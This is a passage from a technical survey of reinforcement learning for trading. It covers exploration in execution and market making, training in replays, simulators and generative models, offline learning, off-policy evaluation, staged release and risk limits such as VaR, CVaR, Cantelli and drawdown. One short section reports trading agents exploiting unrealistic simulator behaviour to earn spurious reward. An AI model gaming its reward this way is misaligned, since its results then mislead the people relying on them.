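These rates determine how often the trader should explore. The loss in an exploitation episode is proportional to the squared error, which for a smooth G is about k^(−1/3) after k exploration episodes. The trader can therefore run about k^(1/3) exploitation episodes before their combined loss matches the cost of one more exploration episode. The algorithm follows this schedule after an initial batch of exploration. Of the first thousand episodes after that batch, about 200 are exploration episodes.

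With high probability, the resulting regret over N episodes grows no faster than N^(3/4) for a smooth G and N^(5/6) for the steep example, ignoring logarithmic factors. These bounds grow much faster than log² T, although N is the number of complete liquidations and T is the number of trading periods. Neuman and Zhang also assume that the trader knows how its price signals behave, whether G is smooth or steep (and how steep), and roughly how large λ and G are.

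Learning during execution is expensive, so *An Offline Learning Approach to Propagator Models* (2023) recommends estimating most of the propagator from existing datasets and leaving only fine adjustments to live trading. Those datasets must still include orders that someone placed, but reusing them adds no trading costs.

### Hidden liquidity in dark pools

When an agent sends an order to a dark pool, it learns the smaller of the number of shares it asked for and the number available. If it asks for 100 and receives 60, it knows that 60 were available. If it receives all 100, it knows only that at least 100 were available, which statisticians call a *censored* observation.

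An agent that assumes a full fill used up all the available shares will underestimate liquidity and fail to correct the error, just as it does when it overestimates price impact. Suppose an agent sends 100 shares to a pool on 50 days, and the order fills on 40 of them. On another 50 days it sends 200 shares, and it gets nothing on 10 days, 100 shares on 10 days and all 200 on 30 days. If the agent treats each full fill of 100 as a day with exactly 100 shares available, it concludes that the pool had 200 shares on only 30% of days. It then sends smaller orders, which can never show that the estimate is too low.

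The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use for patients who leave a study early, corrects this by using each day only in the estimates for which it provides data. At least 100 shares were available on 80 of the 100 days (80%). Among the 40 days when the agent asked for 200 and at least 100 were available, the pool had 200 on 30 (75%). The estimated chance of finding 200 shares is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, twice the naive figure. No estimator can determine the chance of finding 300 shares from these data, because the agent has never asked for that many.

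*Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem* (Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues, 2009) uses this estimator to divide an order among several pools. The algorithm assigns shares one at a time, each to the pool with the highest estimated chance of filling the next share. It slightly raises its estimates for sizes just beyond those it has tested well, so it gradually tries larger orders. Each allocation is therefore either close to the best or likely to provide new information. Ganchev and colleagues prove that the algorithm becomes nearly optimal after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of pools and the size of the order.

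Exploration does less harm here than with price impact, since the agent can send unfilled shares elsewhere. The agent loses time and perhaps a fill at another pool. The proof assumes each pool's liquidity comes from a fixed distribution, regardless of the agent's earlier orders. Traders who detect a large order and withdraw or trade ahead of it would break that assumption.

### Quoting to traders who may know more

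A market maker's fills depend on the prices it posts. *Market Making without Regret* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2024) models this with all prices between 0 and 1. In each round, the maker posts a bid b and an ask a, and a trader arrives with a private valuation v. The trader sells to the maker if v is at most b and buys if v is above a. The maker then sees the market price m and closes its position at that price, earning m − b if it bought and a − m if it sold. It never sees v. If the maker buys at a bid of 0.45, for example, it learns only that v was 0.45 or less.

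The market-making algorithm M3 runs one learning algorithm for the bid and another for the ask. If these produce a bid of 0.6 and an ask of 0.4, M3 swaps them, which never reduces the maker's earnings. M3 can still work out what would have happened without the swap, because a bid of 0.6 would have attracted a seller exactly when nobody bought at an ask of 0.6.

M3's regret over T rounds, measured against the best fixed pair of quotes, is at most of the order of T^(2/3) if either of two conditions holds. One is that traders' valuations are spread out smoothly, with no single price at which many of them cluster. The other is that valuations and market prices are independent of each other and follow the same distributions in every round. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, even when both conditions hold. Suppose one of 1/ε possible bids is better than the rest by ε. Testing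 each bid takes about 1/ε² rounds and loses ε per round, so finding the best one loses about 1/ε² in total, while ignoring it loses εT. Both losses equal T^(2/3) when ε = T^(−1/3). The maker can learn faster by posting a bid and an ask very close together, but it then loses much more per round, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that this does not improve the rate.

If neither condition holds, regret can grow in proportion to T. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues take this as support for the common view that market makers benefit from uninformed traders, whose valuations are independent of the market price, but their proof is weak evidence for that view. The traders in the proof have valuations that depend on the market price in the wrong direction, so they buy when the asset is about to be worth 0 and sell when it is about to be worth 1. The maker could earn about half a unit per round from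 them with the right quotes, but those quotes lie in an interval too narrow to find. Its regret therefore comes from missed profit rather than from the actual losses that informed traders would cause.

### What the order book adds

Traders who don't accept a quote often post limit orders, which the maker can see. *Online Market Making and the Value of Observing the Order Book* (Maran and Restelli, 2026) therefore assumes that the maker learns the trader's valuation v whenever no trade occurs, so information arrives only in rounds where the maker earns nothing. The paper's algorithm starts with a bid of 0 and an ask of 1, so hardly anyone trades and the maker sees nearly every valuation. It raises the bid or lowers the ask only when the data show that the outermost price is not the best one.

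With independent or mean-reverting market prices, regret over T rounds is at most of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if valuations cluster at certain prices. Over 100,000 rounds, the main term of the 95%-confidence bound for independent prices is about 0.09 per round. The constant in M3's bound can be as high as 102, which gives about 2.2 per round. A bound that high guarantees nothing, since regret cannot exceed 2 per round. The algorithm also suits a trader with a loss limit because it starts with almost no exposure and approaches the best quotes from the cautious side. But it relies on traders revealing their true valuations when they decline a quote, and a trader with a large order to fill has good reason to hide them.

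For arbitrary market prices, Maran and Restelli prove a weaker regret bound of T^(2/3). *Optimal Regret for Online Market Making with Limit Order Book* (Vischi, Stradi and Marchesi, 2026) improves this to √T, even when an adversary sets market prices in response to the maker's earlier quotes. This bound still requires valuations to come from a fixed distribution. If an adversary can choose them as well, regret can grow in proportion to T even when the maker sees every valuation.

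All these models let the maker close its position immediately and at no cost, which removes most of the risk of market making. *No-Regret Revenue Maximization in Sequential Market Making Under Inventory Constraints* (Maran, Restelli and Stradi, 2026) requires the maker to hold what it buys until someone buys it. The maker must keep its holding, long or short, within a limit in every round, including while it is still learning, and must finish with no inventory. If it sees only whether each side traded, both regret and the largest holding are at most on the order of T^(2/3). If it sees the order book, both bounds fall to about √T.

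A tighter limit costs money even after learning is complete. If the holding is capped at order T^β, with β below 1/2, regret is at least of order T^(1−β), even for a market maker that knows the distributions of valuations from the start. The best fixed quotes balance purchases and sales only on average, so the holding typically drifts by about √T over T rounds, and a market maker with a tighter limit has to give up some profitable trades to stay within it. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret can be as low as about 1,000 with a limit of 1,000 units, but is at least about 32,000 with a limit of 32 units.

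## Exploring in simulators and historical data before trading live

An agent can make many of its mistakes without losing money if it trains first on recorded prices or in a simulated market. How much it learns there depends on how the training environment responds to orders that weren't in the original data. In a real market, other traders may react to the agent's order by withdrawing their offers or trading ahead of it, and only some training methods reproduce such reactions.

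### Replaying recorded markets

In a *market replay*, a program sends a past day's orders to a simulated exchange in their original sequence, and the agent adds its own. If the agent buys every share offered at the lowest price, the price rises, but the recorded orders keep arriving as if the agent were not there.

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, replayed one morning's recorded orders for a single stock and inserted a buy order twice the size of the best offer. They repeated the test at 100 different moments and did the same with sell orders. The price moved sharply after each inserted order, then drifted back toward its recorded path.

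An agent trained on replays of historical data can wrongly learn that its effect on prices always fades. Suppose each order to sell 1,000 shares lowers the price by 1 cent for the rest of the day. If the agent sells 10,000 shares in ten such orders, it gets 1 cent less per share on the second order and 9 cents less on the tenth, and loses $450 in total. In a replay where the price recovers between orders, that loss disappears. *LOB-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for simulated order books, warns that the usual assumption of no market impact fails for large or frequent orders.

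A replay can also make orders look too easy to fill. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) found that about a quarter of order-book events come too soon after the previous event to be reactions to it. A reaction takes about 29 microseconds, the time a message needs to travel to and from the exchange. Many of these events are probably races between traders acting on the same signal. Public data show only the winners, so an agent cannot tell from a replay how often it would lose such a race.

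### Markets made of simulated traders

An agent-based simulator replaces the recorded orders with trading programs that respond to current conditions. ABIDES (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) is a widely used example that can run tens of thousands of such programs on a simulated exchange with realistic message delays.

Balch and colleagues repeated their large-order test in ABIDES with 100 simple background traders, who bought or sold at random using noisy estimates of the stock's value. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, with and without the large order, so any difference in price came from the order. This comparison is impossible in a real market. The price settled at a new level instead of returning to the old one, which agrees better with standard models of price impact, but they do not claim that either method is clearly more realistic.

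Simulated traders in ABIDES react to the agent's orders according to rules that programmers wrote. For example, traders who have just sold shares to the agent may value their next share differently. Other rules would produce a different reaction, and *LOB-Bench* describes agent-based simulators as notoriously difficult to calibrate. An agent can therefore use ABIDES to practise trading against responsive opponents, but not to learn how far its orders would move a particular stock.

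An agent may also learn to exploit flaws in the simulator. *ABIDES-Gym* (2021), which adapts ABIDES for reinforcement learning, reports that an execution agent learned to trade at low cost, but its reward occasionally spiked because of rare, unrealistic behaviour in the synthetic market. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same danger outside finance, where agents find weaknesses in their training environments that earn them high rewards.

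### Models fitted to past data

A *generative model* is a statistical model that produces new data resembling the data used to fit it. An agent can use one to practise on thousands of simulated market histories instead of the one that happened.

Gelissen and Yuan (2026), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a vine copula, which models the joint behaviour of several assets through relationships between pairs, to the returns of seven assets, including US and Chinese equities and gold. They then trained portfolio policies on a mixture of historical returns and returns simulated from the model. Over a 22-month evaluation period, the average of ten policies grew by 34.13% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 2.31, ahead of six alternatives. Compared with training on historical returns alone, mixed training cut turnover by 41.5% with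 similar growth. But with only 22 monthly returns, the standard error of that Sharpe ratio is about 0.8, even if the months are independent.

The simulated returns do not depend on what the agent buys, which is reasonable only if its trades are too small to move prices. Errors in the fitted model matter for every trader. Gelissen and Yuan bound the error they cause in the distribution of returns by a term of order ε^(1/(2d − 1)), where ε is the error in the model's dependence parameters and d is the number of assets. With seven assets the exponent is 1/13, so halving the bound requires parameters about 8,000 times as accurate. The bound is a worst case, but it gives little reason to trust a model fitted to a few years of data.

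Other generative models produce an order book one message at a time, much as a language model produces text. The agent's orders become part of the sequence that the model continues, so the simulated traders can react to them. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on five stocks. They split a large order into 100 pieces, which made up about 10% of the market orders during execution, and measured how far the price moved. In a second run, they filled the same orders but hid them from the model. The price moved at least three times as far when the model's input included the orders, so most of the movement came from the simulated traders' reactions.

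The models' simulated market reactions to orders were unrealistic. In real markets, price impact grows roughly with the square root of order size (an exponent of 0.5), so doubling an order raises its impact by about 41%. The models' exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and at an exponent of 0.9, doubling an order raises its impact by 87%. Simulated impact was four to seventeen times the real-market level for the chip maker AMD, and about 24 to 100 times that level for the one stock outside the training data. Real impact also falls to about half its peak after the order ends, but none of the models showed a credible decline.

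Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that these models are unsuitable for training execution agents. Models that looked realistic did not necessarily react realistically, and for Microsoft stock, those that best matched historical data tended to have less accurate impact exponents. This fault may not affect every generative model, since an earlier one in *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (2022) produced prices that recovered after an outside trader's orders.

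Noble and colleagues model the trader's market impact directly in their simulator. After a run of purchases, sales become more likely, and this effect fades with time. They tested a strategy that trades on a predictive signal and found that raising the limit on its holdings always increased profit when the simulator left out impact, but when impact was included, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain limit. Ignoring impact would therefore have led the trader to take positions that were too large.

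Noble and colleagues set the size of the market impact to match a theoretical curve, and they recommend using records of real large orders where a firm has them.

### Learning from a fixed record

A firm's record of its own orders contains the market's real reactions to them. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy from such a record without placing new orders. The agent can learn little about actions that the record hardly covers.

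Suppose the record contains ten unusual order sizes, each tried once. Each costs $150 on average, but ordinary price movements add noise with a standard deviation of $500. The order size that looks cheapest will, on average, look about $770 cheaper than it is, so the agent expects to make $620 from an order that loses $150 on average. This happens because the agent chooses the highest estimate, which tends to be the one with the most favorable noise. An agent trading live would discover the mistake by trying the order, but an offline agent cannot try it.

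Q-learning then spreads the error. Its estimate for an order at noon includes the best estimated value available an hour later, so an inflated afternoon value also raises the estimates for earlier decisions that lead to it. A neural network can make this worse because it gives a value even to orders that nobody has tried.

The remedy is to be pessimistic about actions with little data. The exploration bonus described earlier added $2,000 divided by the square root of the number of tries, and a pessimistic learner subtracts that amount. An order of 1,000 shares, tried 400 times at an average cost of $100, scores −100 − 100 = −200. An order of 4,000 shares, tried once on a lucky day at a cost of $50, scores −50 − 2,000 = −2,050, so the agent keeps to the small order.

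Neural networks don't provide a simple count of how often each action has been tried, so programmers use substitutes. One is to train two value estimates and use the lower. Another, conservative Q-learning, lowers the values of actions outside the data relative to those in it. *TT-DAC-PS* (Zaznov, Badii and colleagues, 2026) combined the lower of two estimates with a conservative penalty in an execution agent for ten US stocks. The agent had a lower average execution cost than the standard algorithms in the comparison, and removing the pessimistic estimate made results worse. The experiment supports pessimism as a way to stabilize training, but doesn't test it on a fixed record, because the agent learned in a simulator where it could still try new actions.

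Pessimism also keeps the agent close to what the firm has already done. If larger orders would be cheaper near the close, a pessimistic agent won't learn this from a record with almost no large orders.

### Estimating a new policy from old trades

Before using a new policy, a firm would like to know how it would have performed. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from trades made under an old policy. The classic method, *importance weighting*, gives more weight to days on which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. With n recorded days and a total reward of Gᵢ on day i, the estimate is

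Ĵ = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ,

where wᵢ is the probability of that day's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. The market's own probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the firm does not need a model of the market.

Suppose the old policy places a small order 90% of the time and a large one 10% of the time. If the new policy places each half the time, a large order gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a small one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on the few days with large orders. The effective number of days is roughly the number recorded divided by the average squared weight, which is 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9 ≈ 2.78, so a record of 1,000 days provides about 360 effective days.

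With several decisions a day, the weights are multiplied together. For ten independent decisions, the average squared weight is 2.78 to the tenth power, or about 27,000.

| New policy's chance of a large order | Weight on one large order | Effective days from 1,000, one decision a day | Effective days from 1,000, ten decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as old) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2 | 900 | 349 |
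| 50% | 5 | 360 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 9 | 123 | less than 0.000001 |

A few years of trading records are enough to evaluate a small change to an execution policy, but not a large one. If the old policy never placed large orders, the records contain no information about them, so a trader has to place some before their effects can be evaluated.

One way to reduce the variance is to cap the weights, though this introduces some bias. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) uses such a cap with rewards that cannot be negative, so the cap can only make a policy look worse on average. If a trader's rewards are costs, the cap can only make a policy look better on average. Suppose a small order costs $100 and a large one costs $1,600. A policy that chooses each half the time costs $850 per order on average, but with weights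 capped at 2, the estimate falls to $370. The trader can avoid this problem by adding a constant to every reward before applying the weights, large enough to make all the rewards positive.

### Replacing a strategy only when the evidence supports it

In *safe policy improvement*, a firm keeps its existing strategy, the *baseline policy*, unless the data show with high confidence that a new one is better. The firm estimates the new policy's performance, subtracts a margin for error, and switches only if the result still beats the baseline.

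Suppose the baseline costs $1,000 a day and the new policy appears to cost $900, based on 349 effective days. If the stock's price moves by about 1% a day, the cost of selling $500,000 of it varies by about $3,000 from day to day. A 95% one-sided margin is then about 1.645 × 3,000/√349 ≈ $264, which is more than the apparent saving of $100, so the firm keeps the baseline. Confirming a saving of that size would take about 7,000 days of records, or 28 years.

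It can reduce the daily noise by removing price movements that would have happened anyway, for example by comparing the stock with similar ones. If this cut the noise to $500, the margin would fall to $44 and the new policy would pass.

Testing many policies weakens the guarantee. If a firm runs independent tests on 20 policies that are no better than the baseline, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator* (2026), a study of trading on a decentralized crypto exchange, recommends finalizing every design choice before using a reserved set of test data. A firm can apply the same rule to its trading records.

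Daoudi and colleagues point out that these methods also assume the baseline has tried enough different actions. In practice, a firm may alternate between improving its policy offline and trading with the improved version to collect new data, so each new version adds some live exploration.

### How well simulated results carry over

*Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to hedge options on simulated price paths, then tested it on real market data. The agent remained competitive with conventional hedging strategies. But it behaved much as it had in training, so the simulator's shortcomings left risks unhedged on the real data. According to the paper, its yearly samples are too small for strong statistical claims.

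When a trading policy does badly after market conditions change, the cause may be the policy or the conditions. *Reinforcement Learning for Execution under Dynamic Fees in a Closed-Loop DEX Simulator* separates these causes by testing the original policy and then one retrained for the new conditions. If only the original does badly, it transferred poorly, but if both do, the new market may offer less profit. The paper does not claim that its gains would carry over to other markets.

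*FinRL-X* (2026) moved closer to live trading by using *paper trading*, in which an agent receives current prices but places imaginary orders. Its portfolio strategy ran with daily rebalancing from 26 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. The paper presents this mainly as a test of the software, including its broker connection and order routing. Paper trading can expose software faults, but imaginary orders do not move prices.

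Neither the hedging agent nor the *FinRL-X* strategy traded with real money. Their results give some evidence of how they would perform on new market data, but almost none of how other traders would react to them.

### What banks disclose about live use

In 2018, Bacoyannis and colleagues in J.P. Morgan's electronic trading group wrote that they were running the second generation of a reinforcement learning engine for placing orders. They restricted the actions it could take, trained separate policies for different kinds of order, and used higher-level policies to combine them. The agents learned in simulated markets that, by the group's own account, reproduced only some properties of real ones.

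The paper does not explain whether the engine kept learning after its release, or whether it ever placed a client's order partly to gain information. That matters because the client would pay for the experiment, while the bank could use what it learned on other clients' orders. The account is also eight years old and gives no figures for live performance.

A bank's involvement in research does not always mean that the method is used in live trading. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (Hafsi and Vittori, 2024) reports an agent that outperformed standard execution strategies. Vittori works at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, but the experiment took place entirely in the ABIDES simulator. A well-known 2006 study by Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns used a year and a half of detailed NASDAQ data, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)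 notes that it was a historical evaluation, not a live deployment.

### Starting small

The usual last step is a *staged release*, in which the agent starts with little money and gets more as it performs well. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) recommends moving from historical simulation to paper trading, then to live trials with limited capital. Live trials expose problems that the paper's simulation omitted, such as delays, partly filled orders and interruptions in price quotes.

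Average profit is not enough to judge such a trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, recommends also reporting fill rates, delays, rejected orders and extreme outcomes. It warns that an execution policy with a lower average cost may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk.

An agent learns little about price impact from small trials, because the effect of a small order is hard to detect among ordinary price movements. It may therefore start trading at full size without knowing how its orders will affect the price.

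Small trials are even less informative about rare losses. Suppose that at full size an agent makes $200 on most days but loses $150,000 on one day in 500, for an average loss of about $100 a day. A 60-day trial has an 89% chance of including no large loss and showing a steady profit. After such a trial, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that large losses happen on fewer than about one day in 20. To show that they are rarer than one day in 500, it would need about 1,500 days without one, or six years of trading. Even that assumes the risk is the same every day, whereas large losses often cluster in crises.

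Suppose the firm starts at 1% of full size and doubles its position after every 60 quiet days. It reaches full size after 420 trading days, and there is a 43% chance that it has never seen the large loss by then. The small start still helps, because a bad day in the first stage costs $1,500 instead of $150,000. That protection comes from the limit on the agent's capital, and it shrinks each time the firm raises the limit.

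## How a limit on losses is written down

An agent can obey a loss limit only if someone turns it into a formula, and different formulas permit very different losses. Suppose a strategy gains $5,000 on 98% of days, loses $50,000 on 1.5% and loses $400,000 on the remaining 0.5%, with each day independent of the others. On average, it gains $2,150 a day.

### A limit on the average

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds a cost cₜ at each step to the usual states, actions and rewards, and sets a limit ℓ on the expected total cost. The agent looks for the policy that solves

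maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ ℓ.

The cost can be anything the trader wants to restrict, such as money lost or shares left unsold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety limit and count this one among the most popular, partly because it has the same form as the reward.

If the cost is the day's loss, with gains counted as negative losses, the strategy's expected cost is −$2,150, so it meets even a limit of zero. But over 250 trading days, it has a 71% chance of at least one $400,000 loss, which would ruin a firm with less than that in its account.

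### Limits on rare losses

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) is the smallest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε. Requiring VaR to be at most ℓ is the same as requiring the chance of losing more than ℓ to be at most ε. The strategy loses money on exactly 2% of days, so its VaR at ε = 0.02 is a gain of $5,000. At ε = 0.019, its VaR jumps to a loss of $50,000.

VaR does not measure how large the losses are in the worst 2% of cases. If the largest loss were $4 million instead of $400,000, VaR would still be a gain of $5,000, even though the strategy would lose $15,850 a day on average. A VaR limit can therefore permit strategies that a limit on the average would rule out. It also gives an agent that maximizes profit a reason to take rare, very large risks.

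*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of outcomes. Here it is

(0.015 × 50,000 + 0.005 × 400,000)/0.02 = $137,500.

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that calculates VaR and minimizes CVaR at the same time. It relies on the formula

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(L − η)⁺]/ε },

where L is the loss and (L − η)⁺ is the amount by which it exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. At η = $50,000, only the largest loss exceeds η, by $350,000, so the formula gives 50,000 + 0.005 × 350,000/0.02 = $137,500. At η = $100,000, it gives $175,000, which is too high. The agent can adjust η and its policy together, without first finding out which days are the worst 2%.

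The formula also works when many days have exactly the same loss, the subject of Rockafellar and Uryasev's later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. At ε = 0.01, VaR is $50,000, and the worst 1% of days consists of 0.5% with a loss of $400,000 and 0.5% with a loss of $50,000. The formula correctly gives their average as $225,000. Averaging all losses of at least $50,000 would give $137,500, because it includes days outside the worst 1%, and averaging only those above $50,000 would give $400,000.

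### A bound from the mean and variance

Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of a large loss using only the mean loss μ and the standard deviation σ:

P(L − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for t gives a loss level of μ + σ√(1/ε − 1). At ε = 0.02, this is seven standard deviations above the mean. The strategy has μ = −$2,150 and σ ≈ $29,281, so the bound is about $202,800.

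Tangri and Calliess (2026) use this bound in place of a VaR limit in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. They note that no bound based only on the mean and variance can be tighter without assumptions about the distribution. For example, a strategy that gains about $6,333 on 98% of days and loses about $202,800 on the other 2% has the same mean and variance as the original. The agent cannot tell the two strategies apart from the mean and variance alone, so it has to allow for the worse one.

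Assuming a normal distribution would give a much lower figure, about $58,000, but it would put the chance of a $400,000 loss at less than one in 10⁴⁰, when the true chance is one in 200. Tangri and Calliess found the same kind of error in a simulated robot task, where a normal approximation understated the chance of breaching the limit by a factor of about two million.

VaR, CVaR and the Cantelli bound always come in that order, from lowest to highest. The average of the worst 2% of losses cannot be below the level at which that 2% begins. The Cantelli bound is the highest CVaR that any distribution with the same mean and variance can have. As a result, the same dollar limit becomes stricter as the trader moves from VaR to CVaR to Cantelli:

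| Limit on the day's loss | VaR (gain of $5,000) | CVaR ($137,500) | Cantelli (about $202,800) | Largest possible loss ($400,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| $150,000 | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| $250,000 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| $400,000 | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The strategy has only a 0.5% chance of losing more than $150,000, but it still fails the Cantelli limit at that level. If the firm's only aim is to keep that chance below 2%, rejecting the strategy is needless. The strategy also fails the CVaR limit at $100,000, but that rejection is better justified because a firm usually cares how far a loss goes beyond the limit.

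At ε = 0.005, the Cantelli bound rises to about $410,900, more than the strategy can lose in a day. The bound also treats unusually large gains as risk. A strategy that earns nothing on 98% of days and gains $400,000 on 2% never loses money, but its Cantelli bound is a loss of $384,000. Counting only losses as costs would fix this, but later gains would then no longer offset losses from earlier in the day.

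### Drawdown and limits on every path

*Drawdown* is how far the account's value V has fallen from its highest level so far, P, as a fraction of P: (P − V)/P. Suppose the account starts at $1 million, gains $50,000, then loses $50,000. It is back where it started, but its drawdown is 4.8%. A drawdown limit therefore protects past profits as well as the original capital.

A trader could limit the average drawdown or the chance of a large one. Hsieh (2026), in *On Control of Drawdown*, instead requires the limit to hold on every possible path of returns within a known range. He proves that a policy achieves this exactly when the worst possible loss at each step, including trading costs, is no larger than the *cushion*,

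V − (1 − d)P,

where d is the drawdown limit. With a 10% limit and a new account of $1 million, the cushion is $100,000. Since the strategy can lose $400,000 at full size, the agent can trade it at no more than a quarter of that size, for an expected gain of $537.50 on the first day.

If the worst day happens at that size, the account falls to $900,000 and the cushion to zero. The agent then has to close every position. Idle cash earns nothing in Hsieh's model, so the cushion never recovers, and the agent can't trade again or learn from trading, even though it still has 90% of its money.

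A trader that always risks the same fraction of its account has to be far more cautious. To guarantee a 10% limit over 252 days, it must stay within that limit even if the worst possible day happens 252 times in a row, so it can risk no more than about 0.042% of the account each day. With the example strategy, that means trading at about a thousandth of full size, with an expected gain of about $2.25 on the first day. Hsieh proves that, if returns are independent from day to day, the best cushion-based policy never has a lower expected return than a fixed-fraction policy under the same limit.

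The guarantee holds only if returns stay within the assumed range. Hsieh's numerical example takes that range from 2,910 daily returns on a US stock fund and a Treasury bond fund between January 2015 and July 2026. That period excludes October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell about 20% in one day. He also draws his simulated returns from the same 2,910 days, so the simulation cannot show what happens when a return falls outside the range.

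Wachi and colleagues observe that limits which must hold with certainty usually provide more safety but less reward than limits on averages.

### What the agent has to remember

Suppose two agents hold the same shares at the same prices at 3 p.m., and each has a limit of $100,000 on the day's loss. One has already lost $90,000 and the other has gained $20,000. They should trade differently, but a policy based only on prices and holdings would treat them alike. *State augmentation* solves this by adding the missing history, here the day's profit or loss so far, to the state.

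For a limit on total cost, the history of costs can be reduced to a single number, the budget still unspent. Wachi and colleagues show that limiting the total is then equivalent to requiring at every step that the next cost not exceed the remaining budget. This holds only if costs are never negative. If gains can refill the budget, an agent could break its limit by losing $120,000 by noon, then recover $30,000 and finish within the limit.

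With a Cantelli limit, the state must include the accumulated loss because variance depends on the square of the total. A loss of $30,000 adds 0.9 billion to the squared total if the agent has lost nothing so far, but 3.3 billion if it has already lost $40,000. Limits on the VaR or CVaR of the day's total also require the accumulated loss, because a new loss matters more when the day is already near the worst 2%. When costs are discounted, Tangri and Calliess also add the current discount factor to the state.

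A drawdown limit depends on the account's running peak. Hsieh reduces the account value V and its peak P to their ratio, V/P, because doubling both leaves the drawdown unchanged. Adding such quantities to the state makes the problem larger, but a price taker can update them all from its own account records.

### A charge in each period or a limit on the final loss

The period over which an agent measures CVaR also matters. In every period, Gelissen and Yuan, whose portfolio agent trained partly on simulated returns, calculate the CVaR of the next period's loss, multiply it by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the gain in the investor's utility. They point out that this differs from using the CVaR of the total loss at the end.

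Over two days of the example strategy, the daily CVaRs add up to $275,000, but the CVaR of the two-day total is $221,100, because the strategy rarely has two bad days in a row. The two-day VaR, however, is worse than the sum of the daily VaRs. Each day's VaR is a gain of $5,000, but the two-day VaR is a loss of $45,000, because the chance of at least one losing day is nearly 4%.

A charge in each period can also understate the risk over the whole investment. Suppose there is a 2% chance that news tonight will make a $100,000 loss certain tomorrow, and otherwise there is no loss. The agent calculates tomorrow's charge after hearing the news, so the charge is $100,000 in 2% of cases and zero in the rest. The average charge is therefore $2,000, but the CVaR of the final loss is $100,000.

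### Penalties and constraints

Gelissen and Yuan's charge is a penalty, so enough extra profit can justify any amount of risk, which a constraint would not allow. The two are closely related, though, when the constraint limits expected cost. If rewards and costs have the same discount factor, subtracting λ times the cost from every reward lowers the expected total reward by exactly λ times the expected total cost. The agent can then use any ordinary learning algorithm, if someone finds the right *multiplier* λ.

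Suppose the cost counts only losses, so the example strategy costs $2,750 a day on average, and the limit is $1,100. Suppose also that price impact reduces the benefit of trading more, so the expected profit at a fraction q of full size is 4,300q − 2,150q² dollars. In this example, the constraint is equivalent to a penalty with λ ≈ 0.938, since both lead to q = 0.4.

That multiplier is right only for that market. If expected profits double, the agent with the same penalty raises q to 0.7 and its expected cost rises to $1,925, while the agent with the constraint keeps q at 0.4.

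In other cases, no multiplier λ leads the agent to the best policy within the limit. Suppose there is no price impact, and each day the agent either trades at full size or stays out. The best policy within the limit trades on a random 40% of days, for an average profit of $860 a day. With a penalty, each day of trading scores 2,150 − 2,750λ, and staying out scores zero. The agent always trades and breaks the limit when λ is below about 0.782, and never trades when λ is above that. At the threshold, every trading frequency scores zero, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to choose 40%.

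The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that solving the problem with a fixed penalty can give the wrong policy whenever the best policy under the constraint has to randomize. The penalized problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a best policy that doesn't randomize, and that policy cannot be best under the constraint. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward for each state and action cannot express every problem in a broad class that includes constrained MDPs. Some algorithms adjust the penalty weight λ as they learn, but the policies they try during learning can still break the limit.

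### Which uncertainty a limit counts

Limits on expected cost, VaR and CVaR combine two sources of randomness, the market's and the policy's own. Wachi and colleagues define their expectations and probabilities over both. The policy that trades on 40% of days has a CVaR of $55,000, because on most days it cannot lose anything. On the days it trades, the CVaR is still $137,500. Trading at 40% of full size every day also has a CVaR of $55,000, but it reduces the largest loss from $400,000 to $160,000. A firm that wants to limit the risk of each day's actual position should therefore apply its limit after the agent makes its random choice.

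If a loss limit must hold on every path, randomizing actions does not make it easier to meet, because every action the policy might draw has to be safe for every return in the assumed range.

These formulas all assume that the agent knows the true probabilities, or at least the true range of returns, so they don't account for its uncertainty about them. Gelissen and Yuan distinguish the CVaR charge in the true market from the charge in their fitted model, and an agent can calculate only the fitted model's charge.

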